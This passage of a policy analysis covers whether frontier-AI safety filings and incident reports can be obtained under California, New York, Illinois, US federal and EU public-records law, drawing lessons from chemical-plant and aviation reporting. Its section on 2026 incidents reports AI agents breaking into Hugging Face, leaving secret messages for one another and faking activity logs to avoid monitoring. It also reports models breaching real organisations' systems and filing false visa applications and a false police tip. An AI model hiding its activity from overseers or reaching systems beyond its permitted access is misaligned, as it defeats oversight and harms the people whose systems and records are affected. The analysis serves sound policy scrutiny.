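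There is a good argument that the incident reports and summaries are exempt, because the bill provides for developers to submit both confidentially. This looks like the assurance of privacy described in *Argus Leader*. The bill contains no similar assurance for the full copies of frameworks, although a developer that had lawfully redacted a passage could argue that one was implied.

The largest developers would also have to attach a copy of the framework to the report they file after each verifier's assessment. The department could then hold the same text in two files, one arguably covered by section 5(r) and the other not, and a requester would ask for the second.

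Section 5(r) may also have a drafting problem, because it cites FOIA as a whole. FOIA has a separate exemption for records that other statutes protect, but statutes passed since late 2009 qualify only if they expressly cite that exemption. A court might well enforce section 5(r) anyway, since Congress's intention would be plain, but citing the exemption itself would avoid the dispute.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports, and their copies could then fall under state public-records laws. SB 53's exemption covers only incident reports submitted under that law to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the California Attorney General would need a general exemption to withhold a federal report.

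### The European Union

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the European Commission, including those that companies have sent it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the regulation covers the full frameworks the Office receives. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

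Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work under the Act. It mentions trade secrets, source code, investigations and security. The Commission would probably cite it to refuse a request for a full framework, but the EU's public-access regulation would still require officials to release any part that no exception covers.

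A developer could not count on keeping the whole document secret. In *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a decision to release most of a clinical study report that a drug company had submitted. The company had not shown specifically how releasing each part would harm its commercial interests. But EU courts presume that certain kinds of file are confidential, such as those in state-aid investigations, and they could extend that presumption to files under the AI Act.

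### A journalist makes two requests

Suppose a journalist asks each government for a developer's full protocol. Later, thieves steal the weights of one of the developer's models, someone is injured as a result, and the journalist asks for the incident report. The table assumes that the laws are in force as they stood on 4 December 2026 and, for the federal row, that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

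| Where she asks | Full protocol | Incident report | Who reviews a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing to release unless the state has obtained a copy; if subpoenaed, withheld as an investigation record | Withheld in full under SB 53 | Superior court |
| New York | Nothing to release unless the regulator has required a copy; then probably withheld in part as a trade secret | Withheld as a confidential report, if PolicyRisk's summary is right | The agency's appeals officer, then a state court |
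| Illinois | Probably nothing to release beyond the published copy | Probably withheld, under SB 315's exemption or as confidential business information | The Attorney General's Public Access Counselor, or a state court |
| Federal government | Redacted passages probably withheld under exemption 4 | Probably withheld at least in part under exemption 4 | The agency on appeal, then a federal district court |
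| European Union | Released in part at most, on commercial and security grounds | Probably withheld while an investigation continues | The Commission again, then the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman |

If SB 1047 had become law, California would have had stronger grounds for withholding full protocols than incident reports, the reverse of current law. The Attorney General could have withheld any full protocol in his possession under the bill's own exemption. He would have needed a general exemption to withhold an incident report, probably the one for investigation records.

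An agency that says it has "nothing to release" is not refusing the request. If California has never obtained the protocol, the state has not claimed an exemption, so the journalist has none to challenge. She could sue if she had evidence that the agency held a copy or had not searched properly.

The time limits for challenging a refusal vary. In New York, the journalist has 30 days to appeal within the agency, which must normally decide within 10 business days. In Illinois, she has 60 days to ask the Public Access Counselor for a review. The Counselor works for the Attorney General, who also has duties under SB 315, and this overlap is awkward. A federal agency must allow at least 90 days for an appeal. In the EU, she has 15 working days to ask the Commission to reconsider.

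A requester might do better to ask for the number of incident reports California has received, or for officials' emails about how they handle them, than for the reports themselves, which SB 53 exempts. The state might still withhold parts of the emails, but it could not simply cite SB 53 to do so.

### Lawsuits over safety filings

SB 53 filings are still in their first year, but courts have already dealt with requests for driverless-car companies' safety filings. In 2021, a member of the public asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles for Waymo's application for permission to deploy its robotaxis. The department released a version with Waymo's redactions. When the requester objected, the department told Waymo that it would release the full version unless a court intervened.

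Waymo sued the department in January 2022, claiming trade-secret protection for passages on matters such as how its cars handle emergencies and how it analyses collisions. The following month, a judge in Sacramento granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the department from releasing them. California courts have allowed companies to bring such suits since *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012). A developer could bring the same kind of suit if a California agency decided to release its full protocol, so the journalist might still face the developer in court after persuading the agency.

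The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency, requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. It withheld some details of Tesla's reports as confidential business information, and The Washington Post sued the agency in 2024 to obtain them. Tesla opposed disclosure in 2025, arguing that competitors could use the data to judge how well different versions of its technology performed. An AI developer could make the same argument about an incident report that identified the model and the safeguard that failed.

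Documents can also become public through lawsuits that are not about public records. In California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, for example, the state may submit internal company documents as evidence. Court files in California are open unless a judge finds an overriding interest in sealing them, and the exemptions in the Public Records Act do not decide that question. OpenAI would have to justify sealing each document, even one the Attorney General could have refused to give a journalist.

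## Does confidentiality help oversight or weaken it?

Confidentiality helps oversight when it stops attackers from learning about an unfixed weakness, or when it leads people to report events they would otherwise hide, but it weakens oversight when it also hides what the regulator did with the reports. The incidents of 2026 hardly tested California's exemptions, because the state concluded that the most serious one fell below the reporting threshold.

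### The case for confidential reports

A developer that expects its incident reports to be made public has good reason to interpret "incident" narrowly and write as little as possible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, warns that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that agencies could keep reports confidential to protect proprietary information, while sharing anonymised findings with other companies that might benefit.

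Under SB 53, secrecy should make little difference to whether a developer reports a clear case, such as a death caused by a model that had escaped the developer's control, because the law requires a report. Secrecy could matter more in a doubtful case and could affect how much the developer writes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must give the nature and date of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. An explanation of how the model got past its controls would be much more useful than these details to officials, but also to attackers.

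Such an explanation could endanger other companies too. Bommasani and colleagues note that models often share weaknesses, and a jailbreak written for one can work on many others. They recommend warning everyone who can fix a flaw before publishing its details. They also think companies can give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. That condition matters because an office holding several developers' unfixed weaknesses would attract hackers.

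### The case for publication

Critics worry first that nobody can judge a regulator whose files are closed. An agency could receive an alarming report, do nothing, and face no questions. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement of SB 53 will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. If that is right, the exemption weakens one of the few checks available, because journalists cannot read the official reports.

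Outside experts also lose the chance to find errors. Bommasani and colleagues favour confidentiality for some details, but they observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology. They also reject "security through obscurity", the hope that a system will stay safe if nobody knows how it works. The pool of specialists is small, and people move between companies and regulators. Of the contributors to the November report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the Office of Emergency Services. This does not show that any of them is biased, but people who have worked closely together can share a mistaken assumption that an outsider would notice.

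Companies may also exaggerate how sensitive their information is. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes this criticism in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework would allow "appropriate redactions" for security, trade secrets and proprietary information, which Khan calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Her criticism also applies to SB 53, which allows redactions on similar grounds but requires companies to explain most of them.

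Defenders of confidentiality can reply that legislators and other agencies may still receive a report the public cannot see and demand answers about it, and that a detailed private report is worth more than an empty public one. The critics' best response is that the state could withhold the technique a model used and still publish the date, the type of incident, the harm and the action officials took, none of which would normally help an attacker. That is a good argument against exempting whole reports from disclosure, but it does not justify publishing a weakness that has not been fixed.

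The Legislature's findings in SB 53 support both sides. They describe "public-facing information sharing" as a key instrument of transparency, but the same act exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act.

### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

The United States has faced a similar conflict over chemical plants since the 1990s. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant holding more than a set amount of any of about 140 dangerous substances must send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The first plans, due in June 1999, had to cover each plant's accidents over the previous five years, its prevention programme, its emergency arrangements and a worst-case scenario.

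For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the largest container empties in ten minutes, in weather that keeps the cloud concentrated. It then calculates how far away the gas would still be dangerous and estimates how many people live within that distance.

The EPA originally intended to put the plans online. The FBI and other security agencies warned that a searchable national list of scenarios would help terrorists choose targets, and in late 1998 the EPA agreed to leave the scenarios off its website. But anyone could still have requested the database under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it. In August 1999 Congress therefore exempted the scenarios from the Act for up to a year and ordered the government to study the risks and benefits of publishing them.

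The two resulting studies appeared in April 2000. The Department of Justice concluded that posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of an attack. The EPA concluded that public disclosure would probably make accidents fewer and less severe by giving companies an incentive to reduce the danger. Both could be right, but nobody has been able to test either conclusion directly, because the government never put the full scenarios online.

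In August 2000 the two agencies reached a compromise that allowed some technical assumptions, such as wind speed, to go online, but not the distance the gas would travel or the number of people at risk. To see those figures, a member of the public had to visit one of at least 50 federal reading rooms, show identification and read a paper copy. Visitors could take notes but could not make photocopies. Each month they could read the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, plus any scenarios that might affect the emergency-planning district where they lived or worked.

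These limits let neighbours have access while making it hard to assemble a list of targets, but they also made it hard to compare plants nationally. A visitor reading ten scenarios a month would need almost a century to get through the nearly 12,000 plants now covered. Congress partly addressed this by ordering a separate system for qualified researchers, who could receive the scenarios with the plants identified but could not pass them on.

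Access to the rest of the plans has changed several times. The EPA removed them from its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2024 it launched an online search tool for the less sensitive parts and adopted a rule requiring plants to answer requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. It took the tool down in April 2025, and in early 2026 it proposed loosening many of the 2024 requirements. The special limits on worst-case scenarios stayed in place throughout.

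The EPA could separate sensitive information from the rest because every chemical plant fills in the same fields. An AI developer writes its protocol in its own format, so officials would have to argue over which sentences are sensitive. Khan suggests defining which fields a transparency report must contain and how detailed each must be, which would make the EPA's approach easier to copy.

AI models also differ from chemical plants in ways that no form can remove. A chemical engineer can estimate how far a gas cloud will spread, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model. An AI model could also harm people anywhere, not just identifiable neighbours. And a developer can often fix a weakness in its software, while moving a plant away from a town is difficult. Permanent secrecy is therefore harder to justify for most AI incidents than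 for a plant's worst-case scenario.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

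The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting confidential reports of such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in an online database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

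NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year, but confidentiality may not explain the growth, because air traffic has also increased and filing has become easier. Denmark provides a clearer comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, protected them from punishment and kept their reports confidential. Reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to a 2003 account by Peter Nørbjerg.

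The large increase in reports suggests that the reform worked, but Denmark changed several rules at once. Controllers may have reported more because they no longer feared punishment, or because failing to report had become an offence. SB 53 offers developers confidentiality but not immunity, so the Danish figures are only weak evidence that its exemption will produce fuller reports.

Anonymity is also harder to preserve among the few companies that develop frontier models than among thousands of pilots. Pilots also have a personal interest in preventing crashes. Bommasani and colleagues think reporting works best when those reporting share the regulator's interest in reducing a risk. An AI company may have a commercial reason to keep quiet, so the engineer who notices a problem is closer to the pilot's position than the company is.

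Aviation is also much more open about its worst events. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings, while NASA's confidential system mainly handles mistakes and near misses. SB 53, by contrast, exempts reports of the most serious incidents from public-records requests and does not require developers to report most near misses.

### Did the incidents of 2026 count?

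Developers had to report an incident to California only if it involved death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

| Incident | Did it meet the definition? | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception clause | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, then OpenAI disclosed its models' role |
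| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Almost certainly not | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | No, according to Mission Local | Reuters, in September |
| Anthropic model files false visa applications, May and August | Very unlikely | Anthropic's report and a State Department official, in October |

Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage did not approach $1 billion, so only the law's deception clause could apply. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

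There is evidence of deception. METR found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If they did so to escape OpenAI's monitoring, most of the clause would be satisfied, leaving only the question of whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer for the state could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test were far from causing mass casualties. The other side could argue that the same models had shown they could coordinate, hide their activity and break into another company.

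Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. At the same hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said that the company's investigation was unfinished and that he could not yet give a categorical legal classification, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The state had therefore reached its conclusion before OpenAI finished establishing the facts and before METR published its findings later that month. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement describes the law's general purpose but does not identify which part of the definition the attack failed to meet.

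The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI sent California a report anyway. KQED mentions a statement to Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but doesn't name the authorities. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July. If the incident had been reportable, the 15-day deadline would have expired by 5 August. It might have expired sooner, because Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

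Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of its controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. His claim is plausible, though the state would still have had to decide whether the attack increased that risk.

The breaches Anthropic disclosed in July fit SB 53's definition even less well. Its models treated their targets as fictional companies in an exercise without internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the models connected, and they got into three organisations' real systems by exploiting weaknesses such as poor passwords. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a production database with several hundred rows of data (Kumari, *Anthropic says its AI models breached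 three companies during security tests*).

In two of that model's four runs, it recognised that the target looked genuine but continued, reasoning that it must be part of the exercise. This was poor judgement with real consequences, but there is no sign that the model was deceiving Anthropic. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, which would mean that SB 53 does not cover its part in the breaches.

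According to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026), Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and two of them had not known about the intrusions. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victims of such a breach. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which requires a company that has been hacked to disclose it.

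OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic announced the results nine days after OpenAI's announcement, although the earliest cases dated from April. A confidential report from OpenAI to California might have had no such effect, because other developers are not among the bodies with which the state may share incident reports. One company's knowledge would then have been unavailable to its competitors, as in the 1974 crash.

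Anthropic's announcement was useful even though it left out some details. It did not name the three organisations, one of which Anthropic was still trying to reach. Naming that organisation could have drawn attackers to a system whose owner did not know it was vulnerable.

The public learned about some later incidents from journalists or the people affected. Reuters linked OpenAI to the German website in early September, about four months after the event. In October, Anthropic published a report on several more incidents without identifying the systems involved. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that a model in testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, none of which the department processed. Philadelphia police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false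 tip about a homicide.

The White House then told AI companies that notifying the government and repairing the harm were "not optional", and demanded that they be fully transparent with those affected and the public. It did not specify a penalty for refusing. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' hacking abilities, told Reuters that he suspected other leading companies had undetected or undisclosed incidents.

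California's public-records exemption did not prevent people from learning about any of these events. SB 53's definition was the larger obstacle, since it gave companies no clear duty to file a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could find out. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow set of harms, so that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials, and revising it as evidence arrived. The summer's incidents are a good reason to begin that revision.

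### Between secrecy and full publication

Several arrangements would let outsiders see more without publishing every detail.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised yearly report | Patterns among the incidents that officials reviewed | Everyone |
| Public summary | The company's account of an incident or assessment | Everyone |
| Independent auditor | Internal records within the agreed scope | The auditor; everyone else sees the published findings |
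| Vetted researcher access | Detailed reports, under confidentiality rules | Approved researchers; everyone else sees their conclusions |
| Delayed release | The report itself, without lasting secrets | Officials at once; everyone after a set period |

**Yearly reports.** California's anonymised reports, due from January 2027, will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. If nobody reported the events in the first table, the yearly report could list no incidents for a year in which models broke into several organisations. The number could fall further because SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the office designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as California's, which developers can then follow instead. That standard need not require them to report to California. The yearly report would be more informative if it also gave the number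 of near misses and the number of cases that led officials to act.

**Public summaries** are quicker than yearly reports and can describe a single event, but the company chooses what to include. Anthropic's October report confirmed that incidents had occurred, while the State Department supplied the number of visa applications. With only the company's version, readers would have found it harder to judge how serious the incidents were. Khan proposes that companies also file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone independent settle disputes over redactions. An official could then check whether a summary left out anything important, although the public would still have to trust the official.

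**Independent auditors.** METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave the public far more detail than a short notice would have. It found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the shared message board and that about 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI gave the investigators access voluntarily and limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated the incident, so the public learned much less about the company's conduct than about the models' behaviour.

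A law could prevent this by setting the scope of an investigation instead of letting the company negotiate it. Illinois's compliance audits partly do this. Khan objects that the audits in OpenAI's proposal would not test whether a transparency report was complete or its redactions justified. She also suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

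SB 53 has no scheme for giving vetted researchers access to incident files, but the chemical-plant law offers a model. Approved researchers could compare reports from several companies and publish the patterns they found without revealing unfixed weaknesses. Someone would have to choose the researchers fairly, and a company should not be able to exclude its critics.

Researchers can test publicly available models, but companies' terms of service may forbid safety research. Bommasani and colleagues report that more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter in 2024 asking for legal protection for this work. Such protection would help outsiders find new flaws in released models, but they still could not see what had happened inside a company.

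Software researchers commonly report a flaw to the company privately and publish it after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days for a fix. If California adopted the same period, a report filed on 1 March would become public on 30 May, with trade secrets and personal details removed. Journalists could then judge how officials had responded, and other developers could look for the same problem.

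Ninety days would be too short for some AI weaknesses. A jailbreak might work on models from several companies, and a developer that has released its weights cannot fix copies already downloaded. The state could allow extensions for the dangerous passages if the developer showed why each extension was still needed. The date, the type of incident and the harm would rarely need that protection, so the state could publish them within days.
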